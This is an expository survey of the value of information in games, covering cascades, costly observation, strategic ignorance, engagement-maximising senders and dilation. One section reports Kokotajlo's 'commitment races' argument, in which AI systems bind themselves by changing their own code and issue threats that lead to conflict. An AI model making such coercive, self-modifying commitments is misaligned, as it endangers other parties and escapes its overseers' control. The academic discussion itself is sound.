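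News of the other player's choice may be very welcome or unwelcome, but it can't improve the decision, so its value is zero. Any strategy that gives up some payoff to get the news is strictly dominated by defecting at once. This assumes that the players meet only once and that looking doesn't affect what the other player does. If they will meet again, a player's choice now may influence what the other does later, and defecting may not be best.

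A second-price auction works similarly. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth 100 to one bidder. If the highest rival bid is 80, a bid of 100 wins the painting for 80, and no other bid could win it for less. If the highest rival bid is 120, winning would mean paying more than the painting is worth, so it is better to bid 100 and lose. Bidding 100 is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals bid. It is only weakly dominant, because a bid of 90 does equally well against 80 or 120. Still, a bidder who pays a spy to discover the rival bids is sure to do worse than one who bids 100 without looking, so hiring the spy is strictly dominated.

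The spy would be useful if winners paid their own bids, because a bidder who knew that the best rival bid was 80 could offer slightly more than 80 instead of guessing. The spy would also be useful if the bidder were unsure what the painting was worth, because the bids of better-informed rivals would be evidence of its quality.

### Paying to watch a leader

A player without a dominant action may still have nothing to learn if it can predict what the other player will do. Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, at a price of 12 minus their total output. The leader chooses to produce 4 or 6 units, and the follower then chooses 3 or 4. The table shows the leader's profit first.

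| | Follower produces 3 | Follower produces 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces 4 | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |
| Leader produces 6 | 18, 9 | 12, 8 |

If the follower sees the leader's output for free, it produces 3 when the leader produces 6, and 4 when the leader produces 4. The leader therefore produces 6 and earns 18. If the follower can't see the leader's output, the leader earns more by producing 4 than 6, whatever the follower does. The follower knows this and also produces 4, so the leader earns 16, which is 2 less than when its output is visible.

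Suppose the follower must pay a small fee to see the leader's output. If the leader were certain to produce 6, the follower would produce 3 without paying to look. But the leader could then produce 4 and earn 20. The two firms' plans are in *equilibrium* only if neither firm could gain by changing its own plan alone, so these plans are not an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium without randomisation, both firms produce 4 and the follower doesn't look. Vardy (2004) proved in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* that a fee of any size eliminates the leader's advantage in equilibria without randomisation.

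Slight errors in observation have the same effect, according to *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995). A follower that is certain the leader has produced 6 will dismiss a report of 4 as a mistake. The report can't change the follower's action, so the leader again has no reason to produce 6.

These results depend on the follower being certain of the leader's choice. If the leader produces 6 with probability q, looking is worth the smaller of q and 1 − q to the follower. With a fee of 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the leader produces 6 with probability 0.9 and 4 otherwise, so looking is worth exactly the fee. The follower looks half the time and otherwise produces 3. The leader earns 18 from producing 6. Producing 4 earns it 16 if the follower looks and 20 if not, which also averages 18. The leader therefore keeps its full advantage.

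In a second mixed equilibrium, the leader produces 6 with probability 0.1, and the follower looks two thirds of the time and otherwise produces 4. The leader then earns only 16, so theory alone doesn't determine whether a small fee matters. Experimenters tested the version with errors by comparing perfect observation with two kinds of noisy observation. With practice, participants in both noisy games came close to the outcome in which the leader keeps its advantage.

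Mistakes by the leader may help explain this. *The Fragility of Commitment* extends the negative result to several standard models of competing firms. But it finds that the leader's advantage returns in a *quantal-response equilibrium*, where players sometimes make mistakes, but less often when they would lose more by them. In the example, if a leader who intended to produce 6 produced 4 by mistake 5% of the time, looking would be worth 0.05 to the follower.

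What the follower can pay to observe also matters. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, compare two kinds of competition. When the follower can pay to observe the leader's effort, any fee removes the leader's advantage. When the follower can pay to observe how effective that effort was, the advantage survives if the fee is small. A follower who can predict the leader's effort may still not know how effective it will be.

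A rival can also make free information not worth waiting for. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) studies two players who can investigate a risky project before deciding whether to launch it. The first to launch earns more, and neither can see what the other has learned or done. If both are fairly optimistic, there is an equilibrium in which they choose at random between launching and giving up, without investigating. This equilibrium exists even if investigation is free, because it takes time and the other player may launch first.

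### How a crowd comes to ignore free signals

Other people's choices can also be evidence about a state that matters to everyone. Suppose many people take turns at the guessing problem, with the same state for all of them. Each person receives one free signal that is right 70% of the time and sees all the earlier guesses, but not the signals behind them.

The first person follows their signal, so the second can infer what it was. If the second person's signal agrees, they make the same guess. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out, and we assume that people follow their own signal in a tie. The first two guesses therefore reveal the first two signals. If both guesses are A, a third person whose signal points to B has two signals for A and one for B, so they should guess A. They would guess A whatever their signal, so the fourth person learns nothing from the third guess. The fourth person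 therefore faces the same choice as the third and also guesses A, as does everyone after them.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calls this an *informational cascade*. Each person does best to follow the others regardless of their own information, even though the crowd may be wrong. The first two signals are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. Otherwise they cancel out, and the next two people start afresh. The crowd therefore settles on the wrong guess with probability 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%.

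On average, only 3.45 people use their own signals before a cascade begins, and the crowd's accuracy is 84.5%. A single agent who stops at a lead of two uses the same number of signals on average and is equally accurate. Each person in the crowd is like an agent who may look at just one more signal, and at a lead of two, one more signal can't change the guess. In *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation*, Smith and Sørensen (2005) show more generally that herding is a special case of experimentation by a single person, and that a crowd's mistake corresponds to an experimenter who stops learning before finding the truth.

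If people could see one another's signals, the thirteenth person would be right about 94% of the time, and later guesses would approach 100% accuracy. When they see only one another's guesses, the thousandth person in a cascade has no more evidence than the third. The order of the signals also matters. If two signals for A come before two for B, everyone guesses A, and reversing the order leads everyone to guess B.

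A cascade that has lasted for years can end quickly. Suppose everyone is guessing A because it leads by two signals, and a newspaper then publishes a new 70% signal for B. The lead falls to one, so the next person will guess B if their own signal points to B.

The crowd's accuracy depends on what people do when the evidence is evenly balanced. If they toss a coin instead of following their own signal, the crowd is right only about 75% of the time. If they copy the previous guess, everyone follows the first person, and the crowd is right 70% of the time.

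The economist Abhijit Banerjee published a similar theory in 1992, in which people choose from a continuous range of options and only one exact choice pays. Some people receive a signal that either identifies that choice or is pure noise, and they can't tell which. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, explain that the many options don't prevent mistaken cascades in this model, because a small change in a person's evidence may not change their choice.

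### When each person has to pay

Now suppose each person may buy one signal for a price c. The first person buys if c is below 0.2. The second sees the first guess, which is right with probability 0.7. Another signal would not improve those odds, so the second person copies the first. The third knows that the second had no reason to buy, and so is in the same position. As Bikhchandani and colleagues point out, nobody after the first person buys a signal, however cheap it is. The crowd is therefore right 70% of the time, whatever its size.

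By contrast, a single agent who could buy any number of signals at 0.02 each would stop at a lead of three and be right 93% of the time. Part of this gap comes from the limit of one signal per person. Without that limit, the first person would buy signals until reaching a lead of three, and everyone else would copy a guess that was 93% likely to be right.

The other reason is that buyers don't take into account what their signals are worth to people who choose later. If the second person paid 0.02 for a signal and followed it, they would be right no more often than before, so the signal would be worth nothing to them. But the first two guesses would now agree 58% of the time, and when they agreed, they would be right with probability 0.845. If they disagreed, the third person would buy a signal. The third person would gain about 0.076 on average from the second person's purchase, and everyone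 after that would gain 0.084, so the signal's total value to a large crowd would be many times its price.

If a hundred people instead pooled their money and bought signals before anyone guessed, they would do best to continue until one state led by nine signals. This would take about 22 signals on average, cost each person less than 0.005, and make their guess right more than 99.9% of the time. Without pooling, each person is still right to copy, much as each of Downs's voters is right not to study politics.

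People who copy can even be less accurate than people who decide alone. Suppose the second person misreads the first guess 5% of the time. Copying what they saw makes them right 68% of the time, and buying their own signal would raise this to 70%. The signal costs 0.05 and the improvement is worth only 0.02, so they should copy. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that later people can make the same choice if they all see the same noisy report of the first guess. They are then all slightly less accurate than the first person, but each saves more by not buying a signal than they lose in accuracy.

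A fee for seeing other people's choices, by contrast, raises the crowd's accuracy. Suppose private signals are free again, but seeing all the earlier guesses costs 0.15. The first six people won't pay, because too few others have guessed before them, so they follow their own signals. Everyone from the seventh person on will pay. With six independent guesses to start from, the crowd eventually settles on the right answer about 90% of the time instead of 84.5%. Later people are still worse off than if looking had been free, because the fee is larger than the gain in accuracy.

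### When a crowd still finds the truth

*Herding with costly information* (Ali, 2018) gives conditions under which learning is *complete*, meaning that the crowd's belief is certain to approach the truth. People in this model choose among several kinds of information, and the cost of obtaining it varies from person to person. When people choose from a finite list of actions, learning is complete if, for any positive cost, however small, and however confident the crowd has become, some share of people can obtain evidence that might overturn the crowd's view for less than that cost.

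To see why, suppose the crowd's belief settled short of certainty. Some later people would find it worthwhile to look for contrary evidence, and their actions would depend on what they found. Those actions would inform everyone after them, so the crowd's belief would have to move again.

In the guessing problem, cheaper 70% signals don't meet this condition, because even a free one can't overturn a lead of two. A perfect test could overturn it. Suppose each person's price for such a test is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. When the crowd is 93% sure of A, the test is worth 0.07, so 7% of people will take it. Anyone who guesses B must have taken the test and found that B is true. As long as nobody guesses B, each further guess of A makes the crowd a little more confident in A.

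If the test cost everyone at least 0.01, nobody would take it once the crowd was 99% sure. Learning would be incomplete, but the crowd would be wrong in at most 1% of cases. Incomplete learning is therefore a serious problem only if the evidence that could overturn the crowd's view is expensive relative to the stakes.

The condition is easier to meet if any change in a person's belief changes their best action. Ali calls such decisions *responsive* and shows that the crowd then learns completely if and only if, at every positive price, however low, some people can get an informative signal, even a weak one. Suppose that instead of guessing, people state a probability for A and lose the square of their error. If the first person's probability is 0.7, a 70% signal is worth about 0.029 to the second, who should buy it at 0.02. Buying stops once one state leads by two signals, because another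 signal would then be worth only 0.012. At that point the likelier state has a probability of 0.845, compared with 0.7 when people simply guess.

Ali also considers a planner who makes every choice and sees every signal. If weak signals are free, the planner eventually learns the truth, even when people choosing separately might not. If all information costs at least some fixed amount, the planner stops before reaching certainty, as the hundred people do when one state leads by nine.

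People may keep gathering information when trading in a market, even if they would stop when only making guesses. If many traders buy a share thinking it is valuable, its price rises until it is no longer an obvious bargain. A trader can then use even modest private information to decide whether to buy or sell. Ali finds that flexible prices make traders' decisions responsive to such information, even though each trader can only buy, sell or do nothing. Trading costs weaken this effect, because a trader with slightly better information may not earn enough to cover them.

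### Cascades in the laboratory

In 1997 the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory with free signals. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and another held one "a" and two "b". The experimenters chose an urn at random. Participants took turns to draw a ball privately, put it back and announce which urn they thought it came from. Each draw pointed to the correct urn two thirds of the time. Cascades formed in 41 of 56 rounds, and in each of these at least one participant followed the earlier guesses instead of their own ball. In theory, one in five cascades should be wrong when signals are this accurate.

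Participants follow the theory less closely when they have to pay for signals. Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory*, ran a version in which each player decided whether to buy a signal at a small cost. Only the first player should have bought one, but participants bought far too many. They bought fewer as a cascade continued.

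Kübler and Weizsäcker estimated how many steps of reasoning the participants used and found that only short chains of reasoning influenced behaviour, and that mistakes became more common at each further step. The second player has to work out only that the first one bought a signal and followed it. The third also has to work out what the second concluded about the first. Participants seemed to think that the players before them made more mistakes than they did.

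Someone with such doubts is mistaken about the other players but may be right to buy, given that belief. If the second player thinks that the first guesses against their own signal 10% of the time, the second player should expect the first guess to be right with probability 0.66. Buying a 70% signal raises the chance of being right to 0.70, a gain worth 0.04, so it is a good purchase at 0.02.

A later experiment, *Fragility of information cascades*, asked participants for their beliefs as well as their guesses. After five or more identical guesses, 15% of participants broke the cascade. The others became more confident as the run of identical guesses lengthened, although in theory guesses made after a cascade starts add no information. Some of that extra confidence may have been justified, because if people sometimes break a cascade to follow their own signal, each person who continues it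 provides a little evidence that their signal agreed with it.

### Players who sample each other's behaviour

The theory of cascades and the leader–follower game both assume that players know one another's strategies. *Sequential Sampling Equilibrium* (Gonçalves, 2020) drops this assumption. Each player is unsure how often the others choose each action, and can observe examples of their behaviour one at a time, at a cost. A bidder might study past auctions, or someone might try to remember how people acted in similar situations. Players stop sampling when another example is no longer worth the cost, then choose the best action given what they have seen. In equilibrium, they sample from the behaviour that results when everyone samples and chooses this way.

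A player never samples if one action is best whatever the others do, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise, the player will take at least any given number of samples if each one reduces the payoff by a small enough amount. As long as each sample reduces the payoff at all, there is also a limit to how many the player will take, because another sample eventually barely changes an estimate based on many others. The guessing problem has no such limit, because its signals can keep cancelling out.

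As sampling becomes easier, behaviour approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which everyone's strategy is a best reply to what the others do. Players don't have to reason about what others think about them, because they learn from what others do. Gonçalves shows that sampling never leads to a Nash equilibrium that uses weakly dominated actions, because players always leave open the possibility that others will do something that makes such an action worse than the one that dominates it.

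When samples are costly, the model's predictions differ from the Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, each player chooses one of two actions, *a* or *b*. The Matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the Clasher wins if they differ. Suppose the Matcher's prize for matching on *a* increases. In the Nash equilibrium, only the Clasher's behaviour changes. In the sampling model, the Matcher also chooses *a* more often. The Clasher therefore tends to see more examples of *a*, and chooses *b* more often and sooner.

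Gonçalves checked these predictions against an experiment by Friedman and Ward with six versions of the game. When the Matcher's prize for a was larger, Clashers did choose b more often and more quickly, and they chose a more slowly. Participants who took longer to decide also reported beliefs closer to the point where both actions were equally good. Fudenberg and colleagues predict this pattern for an agent who is unsure how much is at stake.

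## Refusing free information because others react to it

The guarantee in Good's theorem can fail if other people act differently because they know an agent has looked at a free signal. Their reaction can harm the agent more than the information helps. The signal then has negative value, and an agent who can visibly refuse it should do so.

This happens to the follower in the earlier example of two firms that choose their output in turn. It earns 9 if it can see the leader's output for free, and 16 if it can't. In *Value of information in noncooperative games*, Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) proved that in almost any game, some small change to the game will give a player more information and a lower payoff, unless the changes considered are restricted.

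### A report that is better left unread

*Strategic Ignorance and Information Design* (Taneva and Wiseman, 2025) describes a government agency that wants to buy internet connectivity. The agency is equally likely to need solution E or solution F, but lacks the expertise to tell which. It can publish a report on its operations that would let bidders work out which one it needs.

Two companies bid. The small one can invest beforehand in technology for E or for F, which would let it bid low, or it can choose M, making no investment and bidding high. The large one has many other clients and won't invest in a special solution, so it chooses only between a high and a low bid. The table shows the small company's payoff first.

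| Small company's choice | Agency needs E, large company bids high | Agency needs E, large company bids low | Agency needs F, large company bids high | Agency needs F, large company bids low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest in E | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| M (no investment) | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Invest in F | 0, 0 | −2, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both companies read the report. The small company then does better by investing in the solution the agency needs, because it earns 3 instead of 2 if the large company bids high, and 1 instead of 0 if it bids low. The large company expects this investment and bids low, which earns it 1 instead of 0. Each company therefore receives 1.

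Now suppose the large company can see that the small one has not read the report. The large company may have read the report itself, so its bid can depend on what the agency needs. The next table shows the small company's average payoffs.

| Small company's choice | Large company always bids high | High if E, low if F | Low if E, high if F | Always bids low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest in E | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
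| M (no investment) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Invest in F | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

M is better than either investment by 0.5 in every column, so investing blindly is strictly dominated. The large company therefore knows that the small one won't invest, and it bids high, which earns it 2 instead of 0. Each company receives 2, twice as much as when both read the report. The agency loses because it wanted the right solution and two low bids.

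Knowing what the agency needs is worth 1 to the small company, whatever the large company bids. But if the large company knows that the small one has read the report, the large company bids low instead of high, which lowers the small company's payoff by 2. The report is therefore worth −1 to the small company, although it is free and accurate.

### Ignorance has to be visible

The small company gains nothing by leaving the report unread if nobody can tell. It would earn 1 more by secretly reading the report, whatever the large company bid. The large company would expect this and bid low. Taneva and Wiseman therefore assume that each player's refusal is public and irrevocable. The small company could achieve this by submitting its bid before the report appears.

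If the large company thinks there is a probability q that the small company has read the report, it expects 2(1 − q) from a high bid and q from a low one. It therefore bids high as long as q is below two thirds.

The loss can occur even when the contents stay private. *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026) notes that even private information can have negative value in games. In the procurement example, the large company bids low because the small one has read the report, even if the large company hasn't.

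Other players can't react to information that a player acquires in secret. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected that the usual examples of harmful information compare equilibria of two separate games, one with an informed player and one without. He argued that both situations should be part of one larger game in which the players have incomplete information. In that game, a player whose information improves while everyone else's stays the same is never worse off in equilibrium. The others can't tell the two situations apart, so they act the same way in both. Their behaviour is a fixed part of the player's problem, so Good's theorem applies.

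Suppose the large company can't tell whether the small one has read the report, but thinks there is a 50% chance. It bids high, and the small company receives 3 if it has read the report and 2 if it hasn't. If the large company instead thinks there is an 80% chance, it bids low, and the small company receives 1 if it has read the report and 0 if it hasn't. Reading is worth 1 in both cases, because the large company's bid depends only on what it believes. But in the second case the small company would do better if it could prove it hadn't read the report, since it would then receive 2.

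Information is also harmless in some games where everyone has it. *Positive value of information in games* (2003) identifies a class of games in which more information benefits all the players. In these games, the same outcome is the best available for every player, so nobody has a reason to use information against the others.

Taneva and Wiseman list several real situations in which people can visibly refuse information. Bidders can choose not to inspect the land before an auction of timber from US public forests. People who decline an online meeting show everyone present that they did not hear what was said. Drug company executives and regulators have declined to see detailed results of ongoing trials so that they could later deny knowing about a drug's dangers.

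Refusing information can also protect someone else's incentive to invest. Suppose a supplier must buy equipment before negotiating with a powerful buyer. If the buyer will know the supplier's costs, it can push the price down until the supplier gains nothing, so the supplier won't invest. A buyer that publicly commits not to learn those costs may get a better-equipped supplier.

### Writing a report that people will read

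The agency in the example must consider whether the companies will want to read its report. To find what the designer of such a report can achieve, Taneva and Wiseman define an *ignorance-permissive Bayes correlated equilibrium*. In an ordinary Bayes correlated equilibrium, an imaginary mediator who knows the state recommends an action privately to each player, and no player gains by disobeying. The new concept adds an earlier stage in which players publicly choose whether to look at their messages.

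A player who looks receives a list of recommended actions, one for each combination of other players who might have looked. A player who refuses gets no list, so that player's action can't depend on the state or be coordinated with what others do. In equilibrium, players must be willing to look or refuse as recommended, and to follow the recommended actions after any choices at the first stage, even unexpected ones. Taneva and Wiseman prove that the outcomes of these equilibria are exactly the ones a designer can bring about.

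In the procurement example, the small company can guarantee itself 2 by refusing, so it will look only if it expects at least 2 from doing so. The agency can offer this by making its report less reliable. Suppose it sends the small company the real report 80% of the time and an empty one otherwise. Half the time that it sends the real report, it also warns the large company, which then bids low. Without a warning, the large company thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the small one is informed, which is just low enough that it is still willing to bid high. The small company expects 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2, so it is willing to look. The agency gets what it wants 40% of the time, compared with never if it offers the full report to both.

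A designer can also make refusal less attractive by changing what the other players know. Taneva and Wiseman show that the designer may have to give players information that would be useless or even harmful to the designer's aims if nobody could refuse. The extra information lets the other players respond to a refusal in a way that hurts the player who refused.

Sometimes a second player needs to know the state if nobody refuses information, but will punish a refusal only while uninformed. The designer can then send the second player's information through the first player. If the first player refuses to look, the second stays uninformed and is willing to punish.

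Being able to refuse information does not always help the players, even if the designer wants to maximise their payoffs. Each player may be tempted to refuse information that would benefit them all if everyone looked at it. Taneva and Wiseman prove that the changes needed to prevent this can leave every player worse off than if they all had to look.

### Information that destroys insurance

Public information can also prevent people from sharing a risk. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that people who dislike risk may pay to keep the truth hidden until they have traded, a result economists now call the *Hirshleifer effect*.

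Suppose half the farmers in a region will each harvest 100 sacks of corn if the summer is wet and nothing if it is dry. For the other half, the reverse is true. Wet and dry summers are equally likely, and each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks he or she ends up with. If the farmers agree in spring to share their harvests equally, each is certain of 50 sacks and has a utility of about 7.07.

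Now suppose a perfect forecaster announces the weather before the farmers reach an agreement. Those who expect a good harvest then have no reason to share it. In early spring, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 sacks or none, for an average utility of 5, the same as from a certain 25 sacks. Each would give up as many as 25 of the 50 sacks to prevent the announcement. The announcement would do no harm if it came after the farmers had made a binding agreement.

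One farmer can't avoid the loss by refusing to listen, because farmers who had heard the forecast would offer to share only if their own crops were going to fail. To avoid it, the farmers need to keep the forecast from everyone or trade before it comes out.

If only one farmer secretly learned the weather in advance, that farmer could, in a large market, trade claims on corn at the old prices and end up with 100 sacks in any weather, for a utility of 10. The gain would come entirely from the other farmers. Hirshleifer concluded that people may spend real resources on secret foreknowledge even when it is worthless to the community.

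Public information is more useful if people can act on it productively. Farmers who learned the weather early enough to plant a different crop might gain more than they lost in insurance. *The Two Faces of Information* studies this trade-off in an economy without formal insurance contracts. Public information helps people protect themselves against shocks, but it also makes risk harder to share through trade. If sharing risk is the better protection, precise and free public information makes society worse off.

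### Hurrying to commit before learning what others have done

An agent may also want to avoid learning about other people's commitments. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees this in time, because the other driver then has to swerve or crash. If the first driver knows that the second isn't looking, throwing away the wheel is pointless and dangerous.

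*The Commitment Races problem*, a post by Daniel Kokotajlo on the forum LessWrong, argues that avoiding information because others react to it could lead agents to make disastrous commitments. It considers agents who judge their options only by the expected consequences and ignore how those options came about. Such agents give in to credible threats and make threats when they expect others to give in. An agent that learns of another's commitment before making its own has to adapt to the other's. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, before it has learned or thought much, although all of them would benefit from learning more first.

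Suppose each driver receives 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver receives 1 and the other receives 5. If they crash, each loses 10. Before the game, each secretly chooses whether to throw away the wheel or wait and see what the other does. If both wait, both will swerve. If the other driver throws away the wheel with probability p, throwing away the wheel yields 5(1 − p) − 10p on average, and waiting yields 3(1 − p) + p. Throwing away the wheel is better if p is less than 2/13, or about 15%.

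In one equilibrium, each driver throws away the wheel with this probability. They crash about 2.4% of the time, and each receives 2.69 on average, compared with 3 if both always waited.

Kokotajlo's main concern is artificial intelligence, because an AI system might be able to bind itself by changing its own code. In one of his examples, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who tries to bully them. They use different formulas for a fair bargain, so a request that seems reasonable to one seems like bullying to the other. When they meet years later, their commitments force them to fight. Kokotajlo argues that the stakes justify more work on preventing this outcome, though he doesn't claim it is the most likely one.

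One reply on LessWrong is that early commitments work only against agents who give in to them. Suppose two agents must divide $10. One considers an even split fair, but the other has committed to demanding $6, and neither gets anything if the first refuses. The first agent can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less on average than the $5 from an even split, however early the other agent committed to it. An agent with this policy has no reason to avoid learning about commitments.

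Kokotajlo largely accepts that a sensible agent would do something like this. But he points out that such an agent is not a consequentialist in his sense, because accepting $4 for certain is better than accepting it with probability 5/6 once the other agent has made its demand. He worries that real AI systems may reason more naively, at least early on. Other critics say that the policy discourages only agents who expect it. An agent that has already committed to demanding $6 won't back down, and it may have had a good reason to commit if it expected others to give in. Even when one agent sincerely thinks $6 is fair, the policy makes both agents lose the whole $10 about one time in six.

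The debate is unresolved. Even the person who wrote the $5 reply agreed that there is a basic problem nobody knows how to solve in general. More optimistic participants say agents could postpone thinking about their rivals' commitments until they have worked out good principles for bargaining. Another proposal is to make commitments binding only after a delay, so that agents can withdraw those that clash. An agent may also be able to learn about a commitment without responding to it if it chose its policy before seeing the evidence.

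*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, originally argued that an agent can easily resist such influence by making its own commitment before simulating others. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The revised post claims only that the method could keep a small clash between commitments from growing into a disaster.

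### Sources that profit from attention

Some sources of information react by changing what they reveal. A website that sells advertising earns more the longer its readers stay. Readers leave if it immediately tells them what they want to know, but they don't come if it never tells them anything useful.

In *Attention Capture*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2022) study a sender who controls what a reader learns and when, while the reader decides when to stop and act. In the guessing problem, suppose a reader who thinks both states are equally likely can learn the true one only from a website, and each minute there lowers the reader's payoff by 0.05. Knowing the state raises the expected payoff by 0.5, so the reader will spend at most ten minutes on average to learn it.

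The website can use up this whole allowance. It might reveal the answer after exactly ten minutes, or show five-minute advertisements with a one-half chance of revealing the answer after each. Either way, the reader expects 0.5 after accounting for the wait, the same as from guessing at once. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the reader's preferences don't change over time, a sender who always prefers a longer stay leaves the reader no better off than acting at once.

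With the five-minute advertisements, a quarter of readers sit through at least three, so they spend time worth at least 0.75 on an answer that was never worth more than 0.5. Yet each decision to stay was reasonable, because the reader can't recover the time already spent. The next advertisement always takes time worth 0.25 and brings an even chance of gaining 0.5.

A sender can also keep some readers longer by making them less certain. A reader who is 70% sure of A will wait at most six minutes for a definite answer. Suppose the website begins with a free message that confirms A 40% of the time. Readers who get this confirmation leave at once, but the others are now only 50% sure of A and will wait up to ten minutes. The average stay is still six minutes, but this suits a sender who gains most from a few very long visits.

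A promise to reveal the answer after ten minutes may not be credible, since when the time comes the website would prefer to keep the reader waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a sender can solve this problem, even if it can't bind itself, by releasing information gradually so that the reader always has just enough reason to stay. The sender can't take back what the reader has learned, so it has to keep offering something worth waiting for.

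In *Engagement Maximization*, Hébert and Zhong (2022) reach a similar conclusion for readers who can absorb information only at a limited rate. In their example, the reader starts out thinking either choice is equally likely to be right, receives 1 for a right choice and −1 for a wrong one, and loses 2 per unit of time. The platform can send a more accurate message only by making the reader wait longer for it on average.

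A reader who could choose the message would pick one that is right 73% of the time and arrives after 0.11 units of time on average. The reader's expected net payoff would be 0.24, compared with 0 from deciding at once. A platform that wants attention can instead send a message that is right 92% of the time but takes 0.40 units on average, which leaves the reader with only 0.02. A slightly more accurate and slower message would reduce the gain to zero and keep the reader almost four times as long as the reader would choose.

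The reader's belief doesn't change until the message arrives, so a reader who was willing to start is also willing to continue. Hébert and Zhong suggest that in practice such a platform would show mostly irrelevant content with an occasional very informative item, and that its readers would end up with more extreme beliefs than they would have chosen to acquire.

A reader who understands the source and is free to stop never expects to do worse by staying than by acting at once, but may gain nothing. Paying attention selectively doesn't help, because the reader still spends the time but learns less. A time limit alone doesn't help either. If the reader in the guessing problem could stay for only two minutes, the website could reveal the answer at the end with probability 0.2, just enough to make staying worthwhile.

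A reader who misjudges the source has less protection. Suppose the answer follows each five-minute advertisement 25% of the time, but the reader thinks the chance is 50% and never revises this estimate. The reader will sit through four advertisements on average, spending time worth 1 to get an answer worth 0.5.

The reader does better when the platform has less control. Hébert and Zhong show that if there are only two states and the reader's belief can move only gradually, the platform can do no better than the policy the reader would choose. The reader stops once their belief is confident enough, and the platform cannot make the belief jump past that point.

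Charging money for information would also help align the platform's interests with the reader's. The platform would provide the messages the reader values most, because the reader would pay the most for them. It would still try to set a price equal to the reader's whole gain, but it would no longer waste the reader's time.

However, if the buyers are players in a game, a seller may profit by giving some information away. In an example from *Freemium Model for Information Provision*, two investors want to know which of two firms will succeed, and the seller earns more by revealing some of the information for free before selling the rest. The free information lowers the payoff the investors can expect if they buy nothing more, so they will pay more for the full answer.

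## Refusing free information under other rules of choice

Good's proof also makes assumptions about the agent itself. If one of them fails, the agent may refuse a free signal even when nobody else reacts to it. Sometimes the agent has a good reason to refuse. In other cases, critics take the refusal as a sign that its rule of choice is faulty.

### Probabilities that widen

Suppose an agent knows that a coin is fair but has no idea of the probability g of some unrelated event, such as a coup in a distant country. An agent with *imprecise probabilities* considers every value of g from 0 to 1 instead of settling on one. One rule for such an agent, called *Γ-maximin*, is to judge each option by its lowest expected payoff over that range.

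The agent can buy a bet on heads that costs 0.4 and pays 1. Because the coin is fair, the bet is worth 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 whatever g is, so the agent accepts it. Now someone who knows both facts offers to reveal whether the facts agree, meaning heads and a coup, or tails and no coup. The probability that they agree is 0.5g + 0.5(1 − g) = 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads is then 0.5g / 0.5 = g if they agree, and 1 − g if they disagree.

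After either answer, the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, although it was exactly 0.5 before. This widening is called *dilation*. In the worst case the bet now loses 0.4, so the agent declines it and gets nothing. An agent who foresees this would pay up to 0.1 not to hear the answer.

Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* gives a version in which the coin toss is the signal. The probability that Germany will win the next World Cup lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The agent must either pay €0.50 or bet €1 at even odds on a match between the two events, meaning that the coin lands heads and Germany wins, or it lands tails and Germany doesn't. Before seeing the coin, the agent values the bet at 0 and prefers it to paying. Whichever side the agent then sees, the bet's worst-case expected loss is €0.80, so the agent pays the €0.50.

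Savage argued that knowledge can't be a disadvantage because a person is free to ignore it. The agent betting on heads is also free to ignore the answer, but under its rule it won't. If it could commit to accepting the bet after either answer, it would expect 0.5(g − 0.4) + 0.5(1 − g − 0.4) = 0.1 for every g. Without that commitment, it declines after either answer because it assumes the worst case, which is g = 0 if the facts agree and g = 1 if they disagree, and g can't be both. This inconsistency is a serious objection to reapplying the worst-case rule after each signal, but a weaker one to imprecise probabilities, since an agent could have them and still follow a plan it chose in advance. Still, an agent who knows it will reapply the rule does better, by its own standard, not to look.

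### An experiment with urns

*A Test of Information Aversion* (Kops and Pasichnichenko, 2020) tested whether people would give up money to avoid this kind of signal. Participants bet on a ball drawn from an urn of 21. Five balls were green and marked 1, and five were blue and marked 2. The other eleven were either green and marked 3 or blue and marked 4, in unknown proportions. One bet paid €10 if the number was 3 or 4 and €4 otherwise, so the chance of the larger prize was exactly 11/21. The other bet paid €10 on a 1 or a 2. If participants learned that the ball was green, the first bet's chance of paying €10 could be anywhere from 0 to 11/16.

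Participants first chose between the two bets without knowing the ball's colour. They then faced the same choice for a second urn of the same kind, but this time they knew the ball's colour and every prize was €0.50 higher. Finally, they chose which of their two bets to keep. Of the 115 participants, 61.7% kept the bet they had made without knowing the colour, and so gave up the extra €0.50.

An expected-utility maximiser with no reason to favour either colour would not give up money to avoid learning the colour, but a worst-case chooser might. Such a person would give up as much as €0.48 if they thought that between four and seven of the eleven balls were green, and as much as €1.27 if they had no idea how many were green.

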